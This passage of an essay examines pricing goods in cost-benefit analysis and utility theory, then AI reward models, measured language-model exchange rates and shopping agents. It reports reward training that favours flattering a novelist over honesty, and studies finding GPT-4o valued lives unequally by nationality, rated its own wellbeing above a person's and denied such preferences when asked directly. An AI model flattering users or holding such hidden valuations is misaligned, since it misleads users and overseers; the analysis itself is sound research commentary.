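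The missing sum may be small for this rule. Adding up the yearly figures to 2032 puts nitrogen oxide emissions somewhere between 765 tons lower and 220 tons higher than without the rule. In the worst case, each extra ton would have to cause nearly $400,000 of harm to cancel the savings, although including later emissions would lower that threshold. The larger loss may be what a tougher rule would have achieved. *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* reports that in a 2024 analysis, prepared when it was proposing stricter limits, the agency estimated the health benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year.

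The case gives the defenders of shadow prices only qualified support, because EPA did not follow Kelman's alternative either. Kelman wanted regulators to compare lives with dollars without converting one into the other, but EPA reported tons of gas and did not estimate deaths. In 2024, EPA had announced that a tighter national standard for fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and yield up to $46 billion in net health benefits. The estimate of deaths would be hard to ignore even without the dollar figure.

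An unpriced good can also have strong legal protection. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), an advisory by the law firm Arnold & Porter, argues that Congress largely designed the Clean Air Act so that the EPA would set limits without weighing industry's costs against priced health benefits. Leaving a good unpriced therefore counts it as zero only where officials make or defend decisions by adding up dollars. Hubbell and Krupnick accept that the totals often cannot be the legal basis for a rule, but call them a critical part of its public justification. Hubbell once led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating health benefits, so he is defending his own work, though several scientific bodies had reviewed the methods.

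The case also does not show that a price would have changed the result. An administration determined to deregulate might have adopted the same rule even if the total had been unfavourable. Outsiders can also supply the missing figure. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the air-quality losses from repealing vehicle and power-plant standards at about $780 billion.

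### Which senses of commodification apply

A shadow price commodifies a good in Radin's broad sense but not in her narrow one. Under Anderson's definition, whether it does so depends on how an agency uses the price. Market norms alone do not govern how the agency treats people's lives if it also considers the law and the distribution of risk, but they come much closer to doing so if it simply adopts the option with the highest total value.

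Whether commodification in the broad sense does any harm is a separate question. Kelman feared that pricing a good would lower its perceived value, as a thermometer can change the temperature of the liquid it measures. He thought people would soon value their votes less if someone kept asking what they would sell them for. The reaction to EPA's decision gives some reason to doubt that this has happened to lives. Mondaq quotes a 1985 Washington Post headline that attacked the Reagan administration for valuing life too little, and a 2026 New York Times headline that accused EPA of valuing it at zero dollars. After decades of official prices, people were still angry when they thought the government put too low a value on life. But most of them had probably never heard of the value of a statistical life, and a price they do not know about cannot change their attitudes.

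The risk of harm also varies with the good. People already trade small risks for money when they buy bicycle helmets or choose jobs, so the value of a statistical life extends a familiar kind of decision. Hardly anyone has practice exchanging a species or a burial ground for money. Lohmann (1997), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, attributes many of the method's political difficulties to such comparisons, which nobody has experience making. When many respondents also refuse to answer, the resulting figure is poor evidence of how people value the good, and an agency would do better to report the refusals and their reasons.

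A shadow price can also become a price that someone pays. Suppose a government estimates that a ton of pollution does $40,000 of harm. It can use that figure to set a legal limit that companies must obey. But if it instead charges companies $40,000 a ton and lets them emit as much as they like, they are buying permission to pollute, and the objections to selling apply.

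## Whether a utility function gives every good a price

Officials choose whether to put a money value on a life or a river, and the EPA's decision in 2026 showed that they can stop. Reasoning with a utility function does not require putting a price on every good. A scalar utility function gives every outcome one real number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A good has a price only if money can raise that number far enough to offset its loss. A friendship and a bank balance can both add to the number without any bank balance being large enough to make up for losing the friend. Some preferences do not fit a utility function at all.

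### From preferences to numbers

Decision theorists start with preferences and derive utility numbers from them. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, compare a person's preferences to her answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of options, it asks whether she prefers one, prefers the other or regards them as equally desirable. Her preferences are complete if she has an answer for every pair. They are transitive if, whenever she thinks A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she also thinks A at least as good as C.

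A utility function represents a person's preferences if it gives option A at least as high a number as option B exactly when she thinks A is at least as good as B. Every complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of options has such a function. We can build one by giving 1 to the options she likes least, 2 to those she likes least among the rest, and so on. The numbers record only an order, so 1, 5 and 900 would represent a ranking of three options just as well as 1, 2 and 3.

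If there are infinitely many options, economists usually add a condition called continuity. It requires that if she prefers A over B, she also prefers any option close enough to A over any option close enough to B. Complete, transitive and continuous preferences over quantities of goods always have a utility function. Such results, called representation theorems, do not imply that anyone calculates with the numbers, or that the goods have anything in common besides their place in one person's ranking.

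### When a price follows

Irene has $100,000 and her grandmother's violin. Let *w* be her wealth in thousands of dollars, and let *g* be 1 if she has the violin and 0 if she does not. Suppose this function represents her preferences:

*u* = ln(*w*) + 2*g*

At her reservation price *r*, she is indifferent between selling the violin and keeping it:

ln(100 + *r*) = ln(100) + 2

This gives *r* = 100(*e*² − 1), or about 639, so she would sell for about $639,000. The 2 in the function means that losing the violin is as bad for her as having her wealth divided by about 7.4, and is not itself a price. If she had $200,000, her reservation price would double to about $1,278,000, although she would be no fonder of the violin. If she had $100,000 but no violin, she would pay at most about $86,500 for it, since her wealth limits what she can pay.

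Tom also has $100,000, and he has a close friend. For him, *g* is 1 if he keeps the friend, and his function is

*u* = *w* / (*w* + 100) + 2*g*

His utility is now 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. If he gave up the friend for $10 million, his utility would fall to about 0.99. More money would bring it closer to 1, but never to 1, so no sum would compensate him, and he has no reservation price for the friendship. Yet his utility function gives every outcome a number, and his preferences are complete and transitive.

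The ceiling on how much utility money can add does not by itself rule out a price. If the friendship added only 0.4 to Tom's utility, he would give it up for $800,000. A good has no reservation price only when losing it would lower utility by at least as much as any amount of money could raise it.

### Why small risks still have a price

To compare gambles, one needs to know how far apart the outcomes are as well as how they rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the usual way to measure this, using three holidays as an example. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale.

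John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, she ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The conditions include completeness, transitivity and a version of continuity for gambles. Under the continuity condition, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to B when the chance of C is small enough.

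Suppose Tom ranks gambles by the expected value of his function. A job abroad would raise his wealth by $200,000, but there is a 12.5 percent chance that the friendship would not survive the move. His expected utility if he goes is

0.875 × 2.75 + 0.125 × 0.75 = 2.5

This is what he has now, so the extra $200,000 exactly offsets the risk. The same calculation gives the smallest gain he would accept for other risks.

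| Chance of losing the friend | Smallest gain that offsets it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About $80 |
| 1% | About $8,300 |
| 12.5% | $200,000 |
| 20% | $800,000 |
| 24% | $4.8 million |
| 25% or more | No sum is enough |

Losing his friend for certain would lower Tom's utility by 2 units, and money can raise it by less than 0.5, so no sum could make up for the loss. But a risk of losing the friend lowers his expected utility by only 2 multiplied by the probability of the loss, so money can offset any risk below 25 percent. Under the continuity condition, if Tom prefers keeping the friend and gaining a dollar to his present position, he must be willing to accept some small chance of losing the friend for that dollar.

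If 10,000 people like Tom each accepted $80 to run a 1-in-10,000 risk of losing a friend, they would receive $800,000 in total, and on average one of them would lose a friend. An analyst could call the $800,000 the value of a "statistical friendship", by analogy with the value of a statistical life, even though none of these people would give up a friend for that or any other sum.

### Absolute priority

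A person gives one good lexicographic priority over another if she ranks outcomes by the first good and uses the second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. Tom's preferences among certain outcomes already have this form. He prefers any outcome with the friend to any outcome without, and uses money only to break ties.

Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. A visitor wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. Numbering the seats from 1 to 2,000, from worst to best, represents her preferences. Moving one row straight back adds 50, while moving sideways within a row adds at most 49.

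This works for Tom and the cinema because the good with priority comes in separate steps. Suppose instead that a river can have any degree of purity, and that someone always prefers the purer river, however small the difference and whatever the cost. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that lexicographic preferences over goods that vary continuously have no utility function. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, gives a short proof in which the second good needs only two levels. Applied to the river, it runs as follows:

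- At each degree of purity, the outcome with more money must get a higher number than the outcome with less, which leaves an interval between the two numbers.
- Intervals for different degrees of purity cannot overlap, because every outcome with a purer river must rank above every outcome with a dirtier one.
- Every interval contains a fraction, so there would have to be a different fraction for each degree of purity.
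- There are more degrees of purity on a continuous scale than there are fractions, so no such function exists.

If officials measured purity only to the nearest thousandth and money to the nearest cent, a utility function would exist again. But the result can still apply to gambles, because probability also varies continuously. If Tom ranked gambles first by the chance of keeping his friend and considered money only to break ties, Dean's proof would apply, and no utility function could represent his preferences. He would also spend his last dollar to reduce the risk of losing the friend from one in a million to one in two million. Few people treat any good this way, even goods they would never sell.

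### What a limit costs

A law can protect a good by setting a limit, without anyone weighing the good against money. But the limit still implies a dollar figure. Suppose a factory earns 10*x* − *x*² thousand dollars from *x* hours of noisy night work. It would earn the most, $25,000, by working five hours, but if the town allows at most three, it earns $21,000. At the limit, extra time would add profit at a rate of 10 − 2*x* = 4, or $4,000 an hour. Mathematicians call this rate the constraint's multiplier, and economists often call it a shadow price.

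The multiplier measures what the limit costs the factory at the margin, not what the neighbours' sleep is worth. Suppose demand rises and the profit becomes 20*x* − *x*². The multiplier at three hours is now 14, although the neighbours sleep no better or worse than before. If the factory had wanted to work only two hours, the multiplier would have been zero, even though the neighbours' sleep would still have had value.

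A limit and a price can also lead to different behaviour. When the profit from running *x* hours is 10*x* − *x*² thousand dollars, the factory would choose three hours under either the limit or a charge of $4,000 an hour. When profit rises to 20*x* − *x*², the factory would pay the charge and work eight hours, while the limit would still hold it to three. Calculating a multiplier for a rule against selling kidneys therefore does not show that the rule's supporters would accept that sum to abandon it.

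### Refusing to sell a friend

Tom would refuse every offer for his friend because he ranks the friendship above any sum. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that even people who rank friendship this way misunderstand it. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that social conventions partly determine what friendship is, and that they require a friend to refuse cash for ending it and to feel indignant at the suggestion. The same conventions let people take a better-paid job far away, even if a friendship ends as a result. Raz thought that taking the cash shows disloyalty, but that taking the job is usually a legitimate way to balance friendship against other parts of life.

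He then asked what belief explains the refusal. A person who thought friendship no better than money would not hold it in such high regard. But if she thought it better, she should be glad to buy a friend at a bargain price, which Raz thought people also refuse to do. He concluded that friends must believe friendship and money are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Raz held that such a belief "is itself a qualification for having certain relations". Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability, because the failure of comparison is supposed to be part of what the good is.

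In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (2001), the philosopher Ruth Chang replies that someone who judges a friendship to be worth more than a dollar can still be a friend. Willingness to trade the friendship for a dollar would show that the person did not understand friendship, but a philosophical opinion that the two are comparable cannot show this. Chang adds that if friendship is incommensurable with money, then money is equally incommensurable with friendship, so believing that they are incommensurable cannot explain why people regard friendship more highly.

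Chang also doubts that people would refuse to buy friends if they could. Nobody can buy a friendship ready-made, but a lonely man might sensibly give up his yacht if God offered him a life with a friend in return. Raz had admitted that a ranking could explain the refusals if people put avoiding the exchange first, having the friendship second and having the money third. He denied that people think this way, because they do not regard everyone who chooses money over friends as acting against reason. Chang answers that this choice is sometimes a mistake, such as when someone who has the necessities of life but no friends pursues luxuries instead of friendship.

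In place of incommensurability, Chang proposes that a friendship can be "emphatically better" than a sum of money, meaning that it would remain better however much money one added. Tom's function represents exactly this. The idea does not cover every friendship. Chang thinks a stilted acquaintance with the local butcher is worth less than a million dollars. The idea also covers only money for things such as cars and cruises, not a million dollars that would pay for a mother's life-saving operation.

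Chang's dollar case is a strong objection to the claim that friends must hold a particular belief about value. But the behavior Raz describes still needs explaining. Tom's risk calculation partly explains the difference between the cash and the job, because a move usually only endangers a friendship rather than ending it. It does not explain why he would feel insulted by an offer he could decline, or why he might accept a move that was certain to end the friendship.

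Anderson also argues for incommensurability with the example of someone who can save her dying mother only by ending a friendship. Anderson thinks this person should consider what she owes to her mother and to her friend, and that nothing is gained by comparing their overall value. Chang replies that goods can be comparable without a common unit of measurement, and that a person who compares them need not try to maximise anything. Chang is right about comparison in general, but much of Anderson's point still holds, because ranking the options after someone has worked out her obligations does not show that she used the ranking to decide.

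### When neither option seems better

A more serious difficulty is that utility functions require completeness, which means that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. So neither career is better than the other, and they are not equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

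If it succeeds, no scalar function can represent the person's preferences. Any two real numbers are either equal or unequal, so the function would have to represent her as either indifferent between the options or preferring one of them, and neither is true of her.

The same argument applies to prices. Suppose Irene is not sure how much the violin matters to her, and that any value between 1 and 2 could replace the 2 in her function and still fit what she thinks. She would definitely refuse offers below about $172,000 and definitely accept offers above about $639,000. At $300,000 she has no preference either way, and raising the offer to $301,000 would not give her one. She therefore has no single reservation price, even though she would sell the violin for enough money.

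Some philosophers deny that such cases show incommensurability. One option may be better without the person knowing it, or it may be vague which is better, as it can be vague whether a man is bald. John Broome defends the vagueness explanation. Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but holds that they are comparable through a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Ignorance and vagueness are compatible with a scalar function, even if nobody can say exactly which one is correct. Parity is incompatible with one because any real number must be greater than, less than or equal to another.

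Economists who define preference as whatever a person chooses avoid the issue, since she has to choose something. But that definition counts Irene's shrug as a judgement. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements, and many of them think a rational person need not have a judgement about every pair. They require only that she could add the missing judgements without contradicting herself, as Irene could by settling on any value between 1 and 2.

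Gaps in her preferences could lose Irene money. She could sell the violin for $300,000, because she does not prefer to keep it. She would then have $400,000, and she could buy it back for $310,000, because at that price she does not prefer to go without it. She would have the violin again but $10,000 less. Broome replies that she may change her mind if she repudiates the earlier choice, and that something is wrong only if she endorses both decisions at the same time. This defends her against the charge of irrationality, but she would still have lost the $10,000.

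### Putting the refusal into the outcome

To accommodate someone who will not sell, utility theorists can also count how she keeps or loses a good as part of the outcome, so that "kept by refusing cash" differs from "kept because nobody asked". Raz's ranking, which puts avoiding the exchange at the top, works this way.

Suppose Irene thinks that selling the violin would betray her grandmother. Let *s* be 1 if she sells it and 0 otherwise:

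*u* = ln(*w*) + 2*g* − 3*s*

If the violin burned, an insurance payment of about $639,000 would still compensate her, but she would now want 100(*e*⁵ − 1) thousand dollars, or about $14.7 million, to sell it. The finer description captures a difference that matters to her, but it only raises her selling price. The price disappears only if the utility she gets from money has a ceiling, as it does for Tom, or if she gives absolute priority to not selling.

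Broome showed both the appeal and the danger of such descriptions with the example of Maurice. Filipović (2024) retells it in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity. They become transitive if staying at home after turning down the mountains counts as a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

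But this method can make any preferences count as consistent. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who cares only about his returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" may count as different outcomes, Herb is as consistent as Maurice. Transitivity then rules out no preferences, and we learn nothing about a person from the claim that she has a utility function.

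Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only when a person could rationally prefer one to the other. Cowardice could justify such a preference, unlike Herb's distinction. The solution is a problem for anyone who thinks that rationality requires only consistency, because it depends on judging which preferences are reasonable in themselves.

Filipović doubts that anyone can draw the line. Maurice might instead prefer the mountains because he would feel silly staying at home to watch a documentary about them. If feeling silly is a good enough reason, it is hard to say why Herb's odd feelings about car companies are not. Filipović would rather accept that transitivity is a requirement only in some areas of life. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that decision theory assumes a description that includes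 everything relevant to the person, and that judging the description is a task for a separate theory.

Selling a friend is one of the easier cases because most people can explain why ending a friendship for money differs from letting it fade after a move. Only the first treats the friend as something to exchange for money. By Broome's standard, this finer description preserves the utility function without making it trivial. But the description depends on a prior judgement that the sale is a betrayal, and a critic of markets and a defender could each build their own judgement into a consistent function.

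The philosopher James Dreier also proposed testing whether a distinction matters to a person beyond the choice it was meant to explain, by asking about comparisons that could never arise as real choices. Irene could say whether she would rather lose the violin in a fire and receive $1 million from an insurer, or sell it for $1 million. If she is indifferent, the betrayal is probably not her reason for refusing to sell. Mamou objects that such preferences are neither necessary nor sufficient to make a person rational, but he accepts that they may sometimes be evidence.

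### A price, a sale and a replacement

Saying that a good has a price can mean that some sum would compensate its holder, that the good is for sale, or that it is fungible in Radin's sense. A good can have a price in one of these senses without having one in the others.

| Good | Would some sum compensate the holder? | Is it for sale? | Would another of the same kind replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
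| A share held as an investment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A much-loved home whose owner has to move | Yes | Yes | No |
| A vote, for a citizen who does not care who wins | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tom's friend | No | No | No |

A reservation price is a fact about one person's preferences, but whether the good is for sale depends on whether its holder invites offers and whether law and custom allow them. Irene may have a reservation price of $639,000 and still turn away a dealer who asks what it is, and a country may allow kidney sales although many of its citizens would not sell a kidney at any price.

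Radin's worry about treating personal things as fungible therefore does not apply to every use of a utility function. If Irene sells the violin at her reservation price, the two outcomes have the same utility, but she has lost her grandmother's violin and gained other things. The worry does apply to someone who takes the equal utilities as proof that she has lost nothing. The philosopher James Griffin makes a related point about choices that leave people with regret, which is that something can be irreplaceable even when a person can easily compare it with the alternative.

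## AI systems that value everything on one scale

Irene's utility function describes preferences she already has. AI developers often build the scale first. It gives every answer a number, and they then train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to produce answers with high numbers.

### How a reward model scores an answer

In the usual method, people or other AI systems compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. From many such choices, developers fit a reward model, a program that reads a question and an answer and returns a single number *r*. They usually assume that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

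*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his first novel is ready to send to publishers, and it isn't. For illustration, the table splits the score for each of three possible answers into parts, though a reward model returns only the total.

| Answer | Honesty | Kindness | Usefulness | *r* |
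|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: it isn't ready, and these are its faults | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Flattering: it is ready, and here is a polished letter to publishers | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Gentle: it isn't ready, but he should be proud of it | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The flattering answer scores 2 points lower than the plain one for honesty, but 2 points higher for kindness and 0.5 points higher for usefulness. The formula predicts that people will choose the flattering answer 62 percent of the time, and training on these scores would make the chatbot more likely to flatter.

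The formula does not require this rate of exchange. If a lie took away 10 points and the other qualities could never add more than 5, no amount of kindness would make up for it, just as no sum would compensate Tom for his friend. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a real reward with such a ceiling, for AI systems that search for information. The reward adds a score from 0 to 1 for the final answer to a bonus of at most 0.25 for progress in finding the right material, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. But the bonus can still outweigh smaller differences in correctness. An answer that scores 0.6 and earns the full bonus gets 0.85, more than an answer that scores 0.8 and earns no bonus.

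### Exchange rates inside language models

A language model may also have preferences that its developers never intended. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing these with the scores of the reward model used in training. To measure the preferences, they gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, requiring an answer of "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

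They then gave each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and chose the values that best fitted

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has much the same S shape as the logistic function. A single ranking fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples were circular, like Maurice's preferences among Rome, home and the mountains.

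To find exchange rates, the researchers asked about different quantities of each good, such as lives saved in a particular country, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Two quantities are worth the same when their curves give the same utility. If *a* is 1 for both Japanese and American lives, and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japanese lives, one Japanese life is worth about ten American ones, because *e*^2.3 is about 10. If the two values of *a* differ, the exchange rate changes with the quantity.

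Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, traded lives in one country for lives in another at a rate of roughly ten to one. They also report that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and one atheist's life at about ten Christian lives. They note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

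The method partly assumes its apparent result. A logarithm has no upper limit, so with rising curves of this form, enough of one good can always match the utility of a given amount of another, and every pair of goods gets an exchange rate. Even if a model treated a good as Tom treats his friend, a curve that fitted well over the tested quantities would still give that good an exchange rate. The researchers also left out goods whose curves fitted badly, which may be statistically sensible but resembles excluding people who refuse to name a sum for a species.

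*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats completeness as a condition to test in each model, because nothing in a model's design guarantees it. But in a forced choice, an even split between A and B could mean that the model is indifferent or that it has no view. When researchers let GPT-4o give a neutral answer, they found that it consistently valued lives of all nationalities equally.

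The question is also ambiguous. A model asked whether it "would prefer" that a stranger recovers or that it receives $30 may treat the options as two pieces of news, without assuming that the stranger dies if it takes the money. A critic reran the test on GPT-4o, stating who would die under each option, and found much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. The original figures are good evidence of a pattern in GPT-4o's answers, but poor evidence that it would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person.

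### Whether the rates hold in other contexts and newer models

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities stayed similar when they translated the questions into other languages, introduced typing errors or placed the questions among software records. These changes were superficial, and none gave the model a different task.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death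 for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

The exchange rates varied more across contexts than the ranking did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. For a human life and a large sum of money, the highest was 1.89 times the lowest. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double. That does not quite follow, because their rate is a ratio of utilities, and utility need not rise in proportion to money. The dollar figure could change by much more or much less. They also leave open whether a new context changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants. In either case, a rate measured in one context does not reliably predict the rate in another.

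Models are also inconsistent when they estimate somebody else's preferences. If a nonstop flight is worth $80 more to a traveller than one with a stop, a model should reach that figure whether it values each flight separately or states the price difference that would make her indifferent between them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that such methods persistently disagreed in six models, for flights, apartments and hotels.

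Some patterns reappear in newer models. The pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, used a similar method and found only one model, Grok 4 Fast, that valued people about equally across race and sex. This work was not peer reviewed, and it shares the problems of the forced-choice method. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that answers to questions about risk have become much more stable as models have grown. It suggests that newer models may be calculating expected value more often, in which case the stability comes from arithmetic rather than a settled attitude to risk.

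*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) is the most direct test of whether these preferences affect behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the measurements on seven newer models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94 percent of the choices held back for testing. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate text. They told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund either an outcome it had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Judges who could not see the offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

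The models could have done better, since a direct request for more effort produced the preferred version 76.8 percent of the time. Consequences also sometimes mattered. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with unsponsored work. A measured preference therefore does not necessarily work as an incentive, but these results cover only writing quality. The same preference could still matter when a model has to decide whom to help.

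### Whether one number is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), the computer scientists David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that intelligence could arise from maximising a reward. The reward was a single number, which they said could represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. They regarded methods that use several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that a general account of intelligence needs rewards with several components.

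A weighted sum of qualities can rule out a compromise that many people would choose. Suppose one answer scores 10 for honesty and 0 for kindness, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, the third answer always gets 4, while the better of the other two gets at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the compromise. A rule that scores each answer by its weaker quality does select it, and that rule also produces a single number, so the fault lies in adding up the qualities rather than in using one number.

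Silver and colleagues are therefore right that a scalar can represent many more goals than critics often assume. It still cannot represent the previous section's exceptions, such as incommensurable options and absolute priority for a good that varies continuously. Separate scores also make a system easier to correct. If developers find that a chatbot flatters people, they can see which score is causing this and change its weight, whereas with only a total they may have to collect new comparisons.

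### What the alternatives do when goods conflict

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) questions an assumption that many of these methods share. It describes a common view that an AI system should satisfy one person's preferences, or the combined preferences of many people, as far as possible. It argues against treating preferences as basic and in favour of standards that suit the system's social role. The table applies this idea and three others to the would-be novelist.

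| Approach | How it handles the conflict | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Several objectives | Keeps the scores separate and rejects only answers that another answer beats or equals on every score | None yet, because each of the three is best in some respect |
| Constraint | Rejects dishonest answers, then picks the highest total | Plain |
| Written principle, such as "never deceive, and be as kind as honesty allows" | Interprets the words and follows any order of priority they give | Gentle |
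| Role-specific norms | Asks what someone in the system's role owes this person | Plain from an editor, perhaps gentle from a companion |

Keeping objectives separate still leaves someone to choose among the remaining answers. That is an advantage if the novelist can say how frank he wants the chatbot to be, but it is little help to a system that must act alone.

A constraint against lying settles the matter more firmly, since no amount of kindness can justify a lie. But two constraints can conflict. A chatbot that must neither deceive a patient nor reveal her brother's diagnosis can decline to answer her question, but if silence would give the diagnosis away, the chatbot needs another rule. Constraints also depend on measurement, so a system that judges honesty badly will consistently reject the wrong answers.

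A chatbot guided by principles or roles can consider reasons that a total leaves out, such as what the man asked for and who will bear the consequences of his disappointment. But principles and roles need interpretation, and people disagree about what an editor or a companion owes anyone. Training can also bring back the single scale. If developers use a written principle to compare answers and then fit a reward model to the comparisons, the chatbot again learns from one number. The principle still affects how honesty is weighed against other values, but it no longer guarantees that honesty comes first.

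### Which of the earlier objections apply

Raz's argument about incommensurable careers challenges the use of a single scale. Suppose a law degree and a music degree are incommensurable for a student. A reward model must still score one higher or score them equally. If it gives law 2.01 and music 2.00, a system that always picks the higher-scoring option will recommend law to every such student. A human adviser who made the same arbitrary choice would affect far fewer people. The remedy is to present both options when the scores are close, though close scores can also reflect the model's uncertainty rather than incommensurability.

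Radin objects to counting a rapist's gain as a benefit at all. Giving credit in a reward model for a user's pleasure in humiliating someone is the same mistake, even if the victim's suffering always outweighs the pleasure. Developers could give such pleasure no credit and still score everything with a single number.

Raz and Anderson also suggest that some goods depend on a person's unwillingness to trade them. Someone who lies whenever the lie would be kind enough is not fully honest, even if the occasion rarely arises. This counts against giving honesty a finite exchange rate, but not against every system that values everything on one scale, because a large enough penalty for lying can rule out the trade. Anderson would add that an honest person does not decide to tell the truth by comparing totals. That is a fair point about character, but it is much less clearly a reason to reject a chatbot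 that reliably tells the truth.

A model that values people's lives differently by nationality violates Satz's ideal of equal standing, even though nobody has bought or sold anything. The objection is to the unequal values the model assigns. Saying that lives in Japan and America count equally also places them on a common scale, so the objection supports correcting the scale rather than abandoning it.

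Other arguments apply only when a system acts on its scores as if everything were for sale. Walzer's worry about converting one good into another arises if a hospital's software gives appointments to patients who score well as customers. The fairness objection arises if willingness to pay enters the score, because the rich can then outbid the poor. Sandel's claim that a sale corrupts a good applies if a university's system admits a weak applicant because a donation raises her total. In each case, the institution could calculate the same total for its own planning without using it to decide who gets the good.

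The semiotic objection hardly applies to a score that nobody sees, though publishing a table of what each nationality is worth would be an insult. Polanyi's argument about fictitious commodities does not apply either, since nobody's livelihood depends on the price of an answer. Evidence of crowding out in blood donors does not show that rewards weaken a moral motive in a language model, but the motives of people who use these systems might change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so a system can satisfy people by changing what they want. A chatbot that flatters the novelist every day may leave him less willing to hear criticism from anyone, and his higher ratings would then count as evidence that it was serving him well.

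## AI agents that buy and negotiate

A reward model that undervalues honesty leads a chatbot to give bad advice. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take actions for its user, can also spend the user's money. If the user asks for something illegal or something many people find repugnant, the agent may be the first party able to refuse.

### What shopping agents can do

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents find products and pay for them. According to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026), users must review the seller, items, total and card, then approve each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, type of product and time. Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026)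 reports that Walmart has announced a similar option for agents on its own site, with example limits of $50, $100 and $200.

The market is still small. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast that agents will complete $1.44 billion of American online retail sales this year. It also cites a survey in which only 31 percent of consumers were likely to let an agent buy something without review. Retailers can also block agents. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent, citing privacy and security, while steering shoppers to its own agent, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*.

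### One purchase under a payment protocol

Google announced a payment protocol for agents, known as AP2, in September 2025. The project's page, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, records its later donation to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. Suppose Nora wants two concert tickets for at most $200 and will be at work when they go on sale. Under the specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go like this:

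1. Nora's agent drafts two "open mandates", which limit what it may buy and how it may pay. A screen that no language model controls shows them to her, and she approves them.
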